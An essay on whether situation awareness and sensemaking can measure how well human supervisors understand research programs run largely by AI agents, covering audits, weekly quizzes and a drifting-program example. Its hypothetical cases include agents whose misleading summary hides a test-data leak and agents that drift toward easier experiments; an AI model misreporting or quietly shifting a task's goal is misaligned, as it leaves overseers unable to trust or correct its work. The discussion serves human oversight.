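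Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, pointed out that Endsley had averaged only the positive correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so. She had also scored each paper for predictiveness, giving full marks if a single correlation was significant, however many others were not. Her reason was that not all SA is relevant to every measure of performance. That is true, but she decided which correlations were relevant from their results, so her statistics were circular in the way Flach had complained about.

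The median study had 24 participants. With so few people, a correlation must reach about 0.27 to be marginally significant, so the average could hardly have been low. Bakdash and colleagues re-examined 38 of the papers, which reported 241 correlations, and found that the significance filter had removed 124 of them. With all 241 included, the average correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.29. The share of variation in performance associated with SA, which is the square of the correlation, fell from 21% to 8%. Results varied so much that the true correlation in a new study could plausibly lie between −0.19 and 0.66.

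Even 0.29 may be too high. The critics counted another 139 results that papers had left out or described only as non-significant. They also re-examined the papers Endsley had selected instead of doing a new literature search, and ten of those papers had wrongly treated repeated measurements of the same people as independent. The reply to Flach still holds, because SA scores could have failed to predict performance, and on average they predict it modestly, though not well enough to replace performance scores.

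Testing this for research would be a large undertaking. If the correlation were again 0.29, a study would need about 73 programs to have an 80% chance of detecting it. It would also need a measure of how well each program had performed. Conference reviewers' grades would be a noisy measure because reviewers often disagree, even about finished papers.

### An oral exam for researchers

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed the nearest thing to a test for AI research, a comprehension audit that resembles a thesis defence. Independent auditors pick a "contribution", such as a finished experiment or a new dataset, and study its code, results and decision records before telling anyone. They then question the people responsible for up to about 90 minutes, with too little notice for them to cram.

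The people responsible are those who directed the work and accepted its results, no matter how much of it AI did. The company proposes who attends, and the auditors can require others. Participants may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. If they learned something only after finishing the work, they have to say so. The required depth of understanding depends on the subject.

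| Tier | Subjects | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, how the team made its decisions | Thorough answers from at least one person on every important aspect |
| Familiarity | Key findings and the analysis of results | Good familiarity and due care |
| Limited | The model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than the field as a whole understands |

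The auditors grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company has to pause the release of any system that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until the team has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the whole unit may lose its authority to release anything and may have to withdraw earlier releases. A review board hears appeals. Individuals shouldn't face discipline, because people who fear for their jobs have more reason to hide what they don't know.

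Auditors would examine only a sample of contributions. If a quarter of a company's contributions would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of catching at least one failure, since 0.75¹⁷ is less than 1%. If only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits.

Nobody has tried the procedure yet. Bodkin and colleagues call their grading rules immature and propose a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, which would take the auditors about 1,000 hours, or 45 hours an audit. They want the auditors to grade separately and agree at least 90% of the time. They admit that if the pilot found no gaps, it would be unclear whether the staff understood their work or the auditors had missed the gaps.

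The audit solves the answer-key problem better than a freeze probe would, because auditors have days to work out what happened. But its standard is higher for knowing how the work was done than for knowing what the results mean. That makes sense if the main worry is flawed code in a powerful model, but a research program partly needs the opposite emphasis. The audit also has no section on projection.

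A team can also pass collectively without putting its knowledge together. Suppose one supervisor knows that line three's fresh passages came from the archive, and another knows that the test came from there too. Each could answer the auditors' questions correctly even if neither had noticed the leak. An auditor could ask about the connection between the two facts, but only if she had already spotted it herself.

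### How little understanding is too little?

The auditors also need a pass mark. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) had already argued in *Position* that there is a minimum level of understanding below which a person can approve an AI system's work but can't really oversee it. They call it the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. Someone above it has three capacities, and strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. She can verify an output by looking for unsupported steps and contradictions instead of accepting it because it sounds right. She can reconstruct the reasoning behind it without an automated summary when something goes wrong. And she can recognise when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and stop the work.

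On line three, verification would mean doubting the 15-point gain, and reconstruction would mean tracing it to the new data on day 9. A supervisor with the third capacity, boundary awareness, would have refused to close line six until someone had traced the gain.

Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight tends to collapse at the threshold instead of declining steadily, because the AI makes up for what people don't know until something unusual happens. This is plausible, but in their position paper they argue for the threshold without measuring where it lies. The threshold would also differ between roles and fields, so a company couldn't use a hospital's pass mark.

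The threshold isn't quite a measure of SA either. The three capacities belong largely to a person's mental model, and a test of SA also has to measure whether she knows what is happening now. The controller who has just returned from two weeks' leave could have all three capacities and still know nothing about the aircraft on her screen. A supervisor could pass a test of verification and reconstruction even though her knowledge of her own program is a week out of date.

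### Ten questions on Monday morning

In a modest version, the three supervisors might separately answer ten questions just before each weekly meeting. The questions would come from somebody outside the team who has been reading the logs. Four would concern perception, three comprehension and three projection.

| Level | Sample question | When somebody can mark it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which lines have run the largest model since last Monday? | At once, from the log |
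| Comprehension | Has the team compared large models with and without repeated passages, changing nothing else? | At once, from the log |
| Comprehension | Which lines would be affected if the test from week one had a fault? | After someone traces the data |
| Projection | If line seven keeps its five experiments a day, how likely is it to gain three points by day 28? | On day 28 |

Monday morning is a good time to quiz the supervisors because they are about to make decisions. They will probably prepare for the questions, which would be cramming in an audit but is good practice before a meeting. The scores therefore measure how aware supervisors are when they expect a quiz.

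Green and colleagues suggest drawing questions from the "essential elements of information" that Army commanders already list, and scoring soldiers on how completely and accurately they report them, though they stress that nobody has validated this approach. Supervisors could similarly end each meeting by listing what they will need to know by the next one. Half the questions could come from that list, and the rest should come from randomly chosen reports, because supervisors would not list a leak they didn't suspect. Agents could draft the questions, but a person would have to check the answers, because otherwise the agents' misleading summary of line three might become the answer key.

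After six weeks, each supervisor has answered 60 questions. Suppose one of them got 42 right, or 70%. If the answers were independent, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 60) ≈ 0.12

or about 12 percentage points either way, so a colleague who scored 80% may not know any more than she does. The 18 comprehension answers have a margin of about 21 points on their own, and a single week's ten answers have one of 28. Smith and colleagues' participants answered 216 questions in 24 minutes.

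The answers also aren't independent. A supervisor who missed one report may get three questions wrong because of it, and if she was ill in week four, she'll do badly on all ten of that week's questions. If answers from the same week correlate at only 0.1, her 60 answers give about as much information as 32 independent ones, and the margin grows to 16 points. If the aim is to estimate how well she usually keeps up, rather than how she did in these particular weeks, adding questions could not bring the margin below 12 points at that correlation, because there are only six weeks.

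The probe is therefore a poor way to rank supervisors, but individual wrong answers could be very useful. If all three wrongly believe that a fault in the test would affect only line one, somebody should correct them before they decide anything. Correcting them also spoils the measurement, because they'll watch the test more closely afterward. A research group would probably accept that, though a scientist studying SA might not.

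### With or without the records

Gonzalez and Wimisberg's participants scored much better when they could see the display. Whether an open-book or a closed-book score better describes people's awareness depends on whether they check their records when they make decisions. If the supervisors argue about line seven for a quarter of an hour and nobody opens the log, they are relying on memory, so the closed-book score applies. If they always check the log first, a closed-book score understates their awareness.

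The questioner could ask each question twice. Supervisors would first answer from memory and say how sure they were, then answer again with the records open. A supervisor who was wrong but unsure, and then found the right answer, has little to worry about, because she would probably have looked it up anyway. One who was wrong and certain is in more danger, because she had no reason to look. If she is still wrong with the records open, the problem is probably comprehension, and a better dashboard may not help.

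Open-book questions are flawed because they tell people what to look for, and more time can't fix that. Answering "Where did line three's fresh passages come from?" from the log takes two minutes, but no supervisor had thought to ask it. If all three supervisors got it right, that would mainly show that the log was easy to search.

A more revealing test would be to give a supervisor the summary from day 15, access to the log and twenty minutes, and ask what she would check before moving any machines. If she looks for the source of the new data, she shows that she thought to check it without being prompted, which a direct question can't test. Scoring her response takes judgment, though. Wiersma's assessors agreed least about the calls that harbour operators made on their own initiative, even though the scenario was scripted.

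### Answers that nobody can mark yet

Projection questions can't be scored until the outcome is known. If the supervisors answer with probabilities, the questioner can use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

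Researchers have used forecasts like these to test experts on the results of single experiments, but three a week gives only 18 per supervisor. If a supervisor's 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, she will average 0.21 in the long run. Over 18 forecasts, luck typically shifts the average by about 0.04, as much as her advantage over someone who always forecasts 50%. Some forecasts will also never be marked. If the supervisors close line six, nobody will find out what it would have shown, so the marked forecasts will come mostly from lines they believed in.

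Comprehension answers may need marking twice. Suppose on day 15 the questioner asks whether better training data caused line three's gain. The correct answer in the key is yes, because the key follows the agents' summary. One supervisor loses the mark because she writes that she can't tell, since nobody has compared the fresh passages with the test. Two weeks later the leak is discovered, which shows that her answer was the best one.

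This can't happen in a simulator, because the record and the truth are the same. In research, the questioner should keep every answer and mark it twice, first against what the logs showed on the day and again when the program ends. The first mark is fairer to the supervisors and close to what the comprehension auditors would give. The second is closer to Endsley's idea of SA, which depends on what was actually going on, but the group may have to wait months for it.

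## Would another concept fit research better?

A supervisor could get all ten Monday questions right while her program stops working on the problem she gave it. The questions test whether she knows the state of the program, but somebody has to decide beforehand which facts matter. Psychologists and management researchers have proposed other concepts that deal more directly with how people make and revise that decision. They are easiest to compare on a single case.

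### Three weeks of drift

The three supervisors want to know why a training method that works on small models stops working on large ones. In this version of the story, the data are clean and the scoring code works. In week one, 240 of the program's 420 experiments use large models. Those runs crash more often, wait longer for a free machine and give noisier results. The agents increasingly pick a small model for the next experiment because it gives a clear answer by the evening. By week four, most of the program is about improving the method on small models, which is an easier question.

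Every weekly summary is true and gives a sensible reason for that week's changes. The dashboard also shows progress. Suppose small models average 60% on the test, large ones average 40%, and neither kind improves.

| Week | Experiments on large models | Experiments on small models | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 180 | 48.6% |
| 2 | 180 | 240 | 51.4% |
| 3 | 120 | 300 | 54.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 360 | 57.1% |

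The average rises by almost three points a week only because the mix of models changes.

### Knowing and finding out

Sensemaking is the best-known alternative to situation awareness (SA). In 2006 the psychologists Gary Klein and Robert Hoffman and their colleague Brian Moon described SA as the knowledge a person reaches, whether of current data, inferences or predictions, and sensemaking as the process of reaching it, including the strategies people use and the obstacles they meet. Endsley distinguishes SA from situation assessment in much the same way.

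On this account, SA and sensemaking describe different things. Sensemaking is arguably the better fit for research because researchers spend much of their time without a good picture of what is going on. A test of SA can show that the supervisors are wrong about the drifting program, but it gives little information about how they might find out.

In *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2*, Klein, Moon and Hoffman (2006) start from the idea that people always interpret events from some viewpoint, however minimal. They call this viewpoint a frame, meaning the story or explanation a person uses to interpret data. *Data-Frame Theory*, a short statement on Klein's website, defines sensemaking as fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. The frame also guides the search for more data.

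A supervisor who thinks large models need slower training may treat a crashed run as a nuisance, while a colleague who suspects a numerical fault may treat it as her best evidence. They read the same log, but what each counts as data depends on their frame, the explanation they already have in mind. This makes it hard to list the relevant elements of a research program before anyone has an idea of what is happening in it.

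*FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007), a report for the US Army, divides sensemaking into six activities. People can move between them in various orders.

| Activity | What a person does | In the drifting program |
|---|---|---|
| Elaborating the frame | Adds facts and inferences that fit it | Collects more examples of rising scores |
| Questioning the frame | Notices something that it doesn't explain | Asks why so few runs use large models |
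| Preserving the frame | Explains the misfit away | Decides that small models are a useful warm-up |
| Comparing frames | Tests rival explanations against each other | Checks whether the models improved or only the mix changed |
| Seeking a frame | Looks for an explanation when none fits | Goes back through the agents' choices since week one |
| Reframing | Adopts a new explanation, rereads old data and may revise the goals | Sees the rising average as a sign of drift |

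Preserving a frame is sometimes right, since an odd result may be a mistake, but it can also keep people lost. The researchers collected 14 cases of drivers losing their way, and used "bending the map" to mean explaining away whatever didn't match the route a driver believed she was on.

Sieck and colleagues also doubt that anyone has a complete mental model of a complex, open system. They think even experts rely on fragments, such as local causes and effects or rules of thumb, and put them together when they need them. This seems right for research. None of the supervisors can have a complete mental model of why the method fails on large models, because finding that out is the program's goal. But one may know how training speed affects large models, and another may know what noisy data does to them.

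### What the sensemaking experiments found

In one of the report's experiments, 60 people read about a real problem in Kosovo. American soldiers escorted a bus that took Serb students to college. They cut the escort from two armoured vehicles to one and then to none, leaving only a lightly armed guard on the bus. The number of daily riders fell from 60–80 to 50–60, and then to 10.

Most participants (73%) recognised the drop in riders as the main problem. Experience made no difference to this, but it did affect what they asked next. Seventeen participants had field experience in information operations, a military specialty that includes influencing what people in a conflict area believe. Five of these 17 asked why the students had stopped riding, compared with three of the other 43. Only three participants overall suggested the right answer, that the students' mothers were keeping them off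 the bus.

So few people asked the question that the size of the difference is uncertain. But the result is useful because it separates noticing a change from trying to explain it. A supervisor who can recite the number of large-model experiments for each week would do well on a perception question, even if she never asks why the number is falling.

But the program's drift would be harder to notice than the bus's loss of riders. Sieck and colleagues found that people usually start making sense of a situation when something violates their expectations. A bus that loses nearly all its riders violates expectations, but a program that runs 60 fewer large-model experiments each week may not.

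The bus experiment drew on research about scientists. In 1993 the psychologist Kevin Dunbar had people run simulated experiments on how genes control other genes. He gave them a wrong hypothesis to start with, and the results contradicted it. None of the participants who kept trying to support the hypothesis discovered the real mechanism, but those who made explaining the odd results their new goal tended to find it.

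Dunbar then watched biologists work in their own laboratories. The more experienced ones were more willing to give up a hypothesis and investigate an inconsistent result. But very experienced biologists sometimes threw out good data that confirmed their hypothesis, so people can also become too willing to change their frame.

These findings support the claim that sensemaking matters in research, but the evidence for the six activities is weaker. In another experiment by Sieck and colleagues, 11 officers read situation reports from Bosnia and explained what they thought was going on. The reports covered several months, much as a supervisor's weekly summaries might, although the officers read them within two hours. The researchers sorted the officers' statements into only three kinds because the data didn't support finer distinctions. Experts and novices divided their thinking among the three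 in similar proportions, and both mostly elaborated the frame they already had.

Sieck and colleagues concluded that experts and novices make sense of events in broadly the same way, and that experts do it better mainly because they have richer mental models. This weakens the case for replacing SA with sensemaking, because mental models are also central to Endsley's model. The clearest exception is the habit of asking simple questions about whatever doesn't fit, which supervisors could presumably learn.

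### Weick's version

The American organisational psychologist Karl Weick introduced sensemaking to the study of organisations in the late 1960s. He described it as a continuous social process in which people act first and work out afterwards what they were doing, partly by talking to one another. Their actions also create some of the circumstances they later have to interpret.

Weick's best-known example is the Mann Gulch fire, which killed 13 firefighters in Montana in 1949. The crew had expected a fire they could control by ten the next morning, and they kept treating it that way as it grew. When it raced towards them, the foreman burned a patch of grass and told his men to lie down in the ashes with him, but none of them did. Weick argued in 1993 that the men had lost their shared account of what was happening and had then stopped working as a group.

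A research program is much safer, but Weick offers the best explanation of how its question could change without anyone deciding to change it. By week four, the supervisors may say that they always meant to get the method working well on small models before returning to large ones. They may say this sincerely, having looked back at what they did and found a reasonable purpose in it.

Weick also held that people prefer a plausible account to an accurate one, and that obsessing over accuracy is of little practical help when events are open to several interpretations. That may be good advice for a manager who has to get people moving, but it is poor advice for researchers whose agents can write a plausible account of anything. His description may still fit researchers, though, because they also tell themselves plausible stories.

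### Endsley's reply

In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, Endsley treats sensemaking as an unusually effortful way of reaching comprehension (Level 2). People who are driving, flying or controlling air traffic seldom have time to deliberate consciously. They recognise most situations at once and deliberate only about the exceptions. She also argues that sensemaking explains past events, whereas SA is typically forward-looking.

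Endsley's point about effort depends on the work being fast. Research supervisors have time to deliberate, and they meet few programs similar enough to earlier ones to recognise at a glance. Deliberate sensemaking may therefore be the usual way they come to understand a program, even if it is the exception in a radar room. Endsley could accept this and keep her model, since the supervisors would still end up with better or worse SA.

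The contrast between looking back and looking forward fits Weick's view of sensemaking better than Klein's. In *Klein et al*, Matuschak lists eight functions of sensemaking from a 2007 account by Klein and others. These include anticipating trouble and projecting future states, as well as explaining past events.

### When the frame is wrong

In her reply, Endsley also assumes that comprehension is one thing. Lundberg questions this in *Situation awareness systems, states and processes*, arguing that her levels don't separate the frames a person considers from the inferences made within a frame. A frame is an account of what is going on, and the inferences, which he calls implications, fill in the details. For example, if a fire service has sent out its ladder vehicle, a dispatcher may frame the situation as a gap in the area's cover. The gap's size and duration are implications.

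In routine air traffic control, the frame is rarely in doubt. Lundberg describes a controller who looks at an aircraft's radar label, the wind display and the runway in one quick sweep, then clears the aircraft to land. The controller is checking whether the expected landing can go ahead and doesn't need to form a new idea of what is going on.

In research, a new idea of what is going on may be the main achievement. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, radio astronomers at Bell Laboratories, found that their antenna picked up a faint hiss from every direction. They suspected a fault and spent months looking for it, even cleaning out pigeon droppings. They measured the hiss accurately and reasoned well about what could cause it, but it became evidence for the Big Bang only after they learned that physicists at Princeton expected to find radiation left over from the early universe. They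 won a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 1978.

Penzias and Wilson would probably have done very well on a comprehension test in 1964 if it had covered which sources of noise they had ruled out. A single Level 2 score can't distinguish people who reason badly from people who reason well within the wrong frame.

Endsley's classification of errors covers such cases because it includes using a wrong mental model. The term "error" fits a pilot who applies one aircraft's procedures to another, because her instructor knows the right ones. It seems harsh to call the astronomers' frame an error when nobody around them had a better one.

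Lundberg also names two obstacles to finding the right frame. People may fail to imagine a kind of situation before it occurs, or they may be unable to accept that it is occurring because it is unusual or inconvenient. The second obstacle could easily affect the supervisors. They can count the large-model experiments at any time, but they would then have to admit that much of a month's work had not served its purpose.

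The distinction between frames and implications therefore matters more in research than in air traffic control. Even so, research groups mostly work within a frame. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn called this normal science. Someone still has to know which runs crashed and which results share a flaw. A research group could keep the three levels of situation awareness but split comprehension in two, asking supervisors both what follows from the current explanation and what else might explain a result.

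### Does each concept have its own timescale?

A table that appears in online introductions to SA seems to settle the question by dividing the concepts according to their aims.

| Aim | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical (short-term) | Situation assessment | Situation awareness |
| Strategic (long-term) | Sensemaking | Understanding |
| Scientific (longer-term) | Analysis | Prediction |

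The table, which would exclude both SA and sensemaking from a research program, cites no experiment or survey. Its only stated source is a personal communication of 6 November 2007 from S. M. Fiore, a cognitive scientist who studies teams. According to the text that usually accompanies it, writers on aviation and military operations more often use "situation awareness", while writers on industry and organisations more often use "sensemaking". The first two rows therefore describe a convention about vocabulary.

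The table doesn't separate kinds of thinking well. Sieck and colleagues tested their model on cases from firefighting, neonatal intensive care and an infantry ambush, all short-term work, while Endsley and Jones applied SA to a whole war. The last row is the oddest because it lists prediction only under science, although projection is one of Endsley's levels and works far better in a radar room than in research.

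The table does reflect one real difference, which is that people need time to deliberate. That is a reason to expect more deliberate sensemaking in slow work, but not to expect less situation awareness.

### Is situation awareness only a label?

Dekker and Hollnagel's 2004 objection is more fundamental than any of these proposals. If SA is a folk model, there is little point in asking whether it transfers to research. A folk model, in their sense, cannot be refuted, is easily stretched to situations it was never meant for, and replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts.

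They used complacency with automation as their main example, but meant the criticism to cover SA as well. For example, attributing the drift to the supervisors' loss of situation awareness only renames the fact that they didn't notice it. An explanation would include the rising average, the summaries that gave a good reason for each change, and the agents' preference for quick runs.

The criticism that situation awareness (SA) is stretched too far applies to moving the concept from the cockpit to the laboratory. People who talk about a research group's "situational awareness" without saying what its members need to know, or how to check whether they know it, are doing what Dekker and Hollnagel warned against.

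In their 2008 reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concept of SA as well as its measures. They pointed to the large body of experiments behind it and argued that it is useful for diagnosis. An operator who fails because she has too much to do needs a different remedy from one who misunderstands the situation. SA is also more than a label, because researchers can check what a person believes against a "ground truth", the actual state of the world.

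The reply is convincing where such a check exists. Someone could find out in minutes whether a supervisor knows that only 60 of last week's experiments used large models. If she thinks the number is about 200, "poor SA" describes a specific error that her colleagues can correct. The reply is weaker for questions such as whether the small-model results are worth having, because nobody can look up the answer.

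The critics reply that a large body of evidence doesn't show that a concept is good, because researchers who accept a model collect the kind of data it calls for. They also object to the idea that awareness is a copy of the world inside someone's head. In a commentary on Endsley's model, Flach (2015) contrasts this idea with a view of mind and situation as a single system, in which the mind is a means of adapting to what situations demand. On that view, researchers should study what the situation makes easy or hard to do at least as closely as what the person knows.

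Dekker has also warned that the label can do harm. In 2006 a ferry sank off British Columbia and two passengers died. A court convicted the officer in charge of navigation in 2013, and critics of SA say the prosecution relied on his duty to maintain situation awareness. Supervisors of automated research also answer for work they can't fully follow. If a company concludes after a bad result that its supervisors "lost awareness", it may blame three people for a problem caused by the volume of reports, which is 420 a week.

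The objections justify using SA only for specific knowledge that people can check independently of how the research turned out, but they don't show that such knowledge is unimportant. Sensemaking has the same weakness when people use it loosely, since "the team failed to make sense of the data" explains no more than "the team lost situation awareness".

### Concepts built for slow change

Business strategists have studied slow change for decades. In 1975 Igor Ansoff, a Russian-American management theorist, argued that companies should respond to "weak signals", meaning early and incomplete signs of an important change. A company that waits for complete information may have no time left to act on it. He proposed matching the response to the quality of the information, so a vague sign might justify only looking closer and keeping options open, while a clear one would justify acting.

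A strategic early warning system turns this into a routine. Staff scan for possible signs of change, work out what they could mean and how they might develop, and prepare a response. Foresight looks further ahead, often through scenarios, which describe several possible futures. Planners at the oil company Shell used scenarios in the early 1970s to get managers thinking about a sharp rise in oil prices, which came in 1973.

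The timescale of an early warning system suits a research program better than the cockpit's does, and the system doesn't need a sudden anomaly to trigger it. But weak signals are easiest to recognise in hindsight. Suppose five of a week's 420 reports contain a real warning, and an agent catches four of them but wrongly flags 10% of the other 415. It will flag about 46 reports, and only about one in eleven of those will contain a real warning.

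Companies also use these methods mainly to monitor what happens outside the company. The methods might alert the supervisors to another laboratory's work on the same question, which none of the other concepts would specifically lead them to look for. But the drift comes from inside the program, so the supervisors would need to use the same methods on their own program.

### Advice for the drifting program

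| Approach | What the supervisors would look for | What they would do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | How many runs use large models, what this means for the question and where the trend leads | Restore the runs that the question needs |
| Data/frame model | Anything that "we are making progress" doesn't explain | Test other explanations for the rising average, and reconsider the question if necessary |
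| Weick's sensemaking | Changes in how the team describes its purpose | Compare this week's description with the one from week one |
| The critics of SA | What makes small models the easier choice | Change the agents' instructions, the queue or the dashboard |
| Early warning | A fall below a limit chosen in advance | Investigate first, and act more strongly as the signs become clearer |

A supervisor with good SA would catch this drift if she still had the original goal in mind. She would know that large-model runs are falling by 60 a week, understand that the question depends on them and foresee that none will be left in week five. But SA concerns whatever matters to a person's goals, so if her idea of the goal has shifted with the program, the number of large-model runs no longer seems relevant. A Monday quiz based on what the supervisors listed at their last meeting would drift too. Weick's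 approach helps most here because it leads the supervisors to compare their current account of their purpose with the one they gave at the start.

The choice of comparison also determines when an early warning system would alert the supervisors to the drift. If the alarm goes off when the number of large-model runs halves from one week to the next, they won't be alerted until the end of week four, when the number drops from 120 to 60. If it goes off when large models account for less than half of a week's experiments, they will be alerted at the end of week two.

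Those two weeks make it harder to catch up. At the original rate, the program would have run 1,440 experiments on large models in six weeks. At the end of week two, it would be only 60 behind that rate. By the end of week four, it has run 600, so to reach 1,440 the supervisors would have to use large models for all 840 remaining experiments.

The approaches differ most on what to do next. Someone concerned only with SA would take the original question as the goal and steer the program back to it. Someone using the data/frame model would first ask whether the agents had stumbled on a better question. Suppose the small models, when trained faster, start to fail in the same way as the large ones. Studying small models might then be the quickest way to explain the failure of large ones, and a supervisor who insisted on the original mix would waste that discovery.

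From the outside, a team that has found a better question looks much like one that has drifted from its original question, but the first team can point to the result that justified the change. In the case as described, the supervisors can point only to a series of small conveniences.

Critics of SA would add that steering the program back once won't be enough. If quick runs still get machines first and the dashboard still shows one average for all models, the agents will probably drift towards small models again, however well the supervisors understand what happened. Separate averages for large and small models would have stayed at 40% and 60% for all four weeks.

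The supervisors can follow most of this advice together, but using a fixed alarm conflicts with staying open to changing the question. An alarm tied to the original question will go off even when they have changed it for a good reason. They would then have to record the new question and the result that led to it, and choose a new limit to match.
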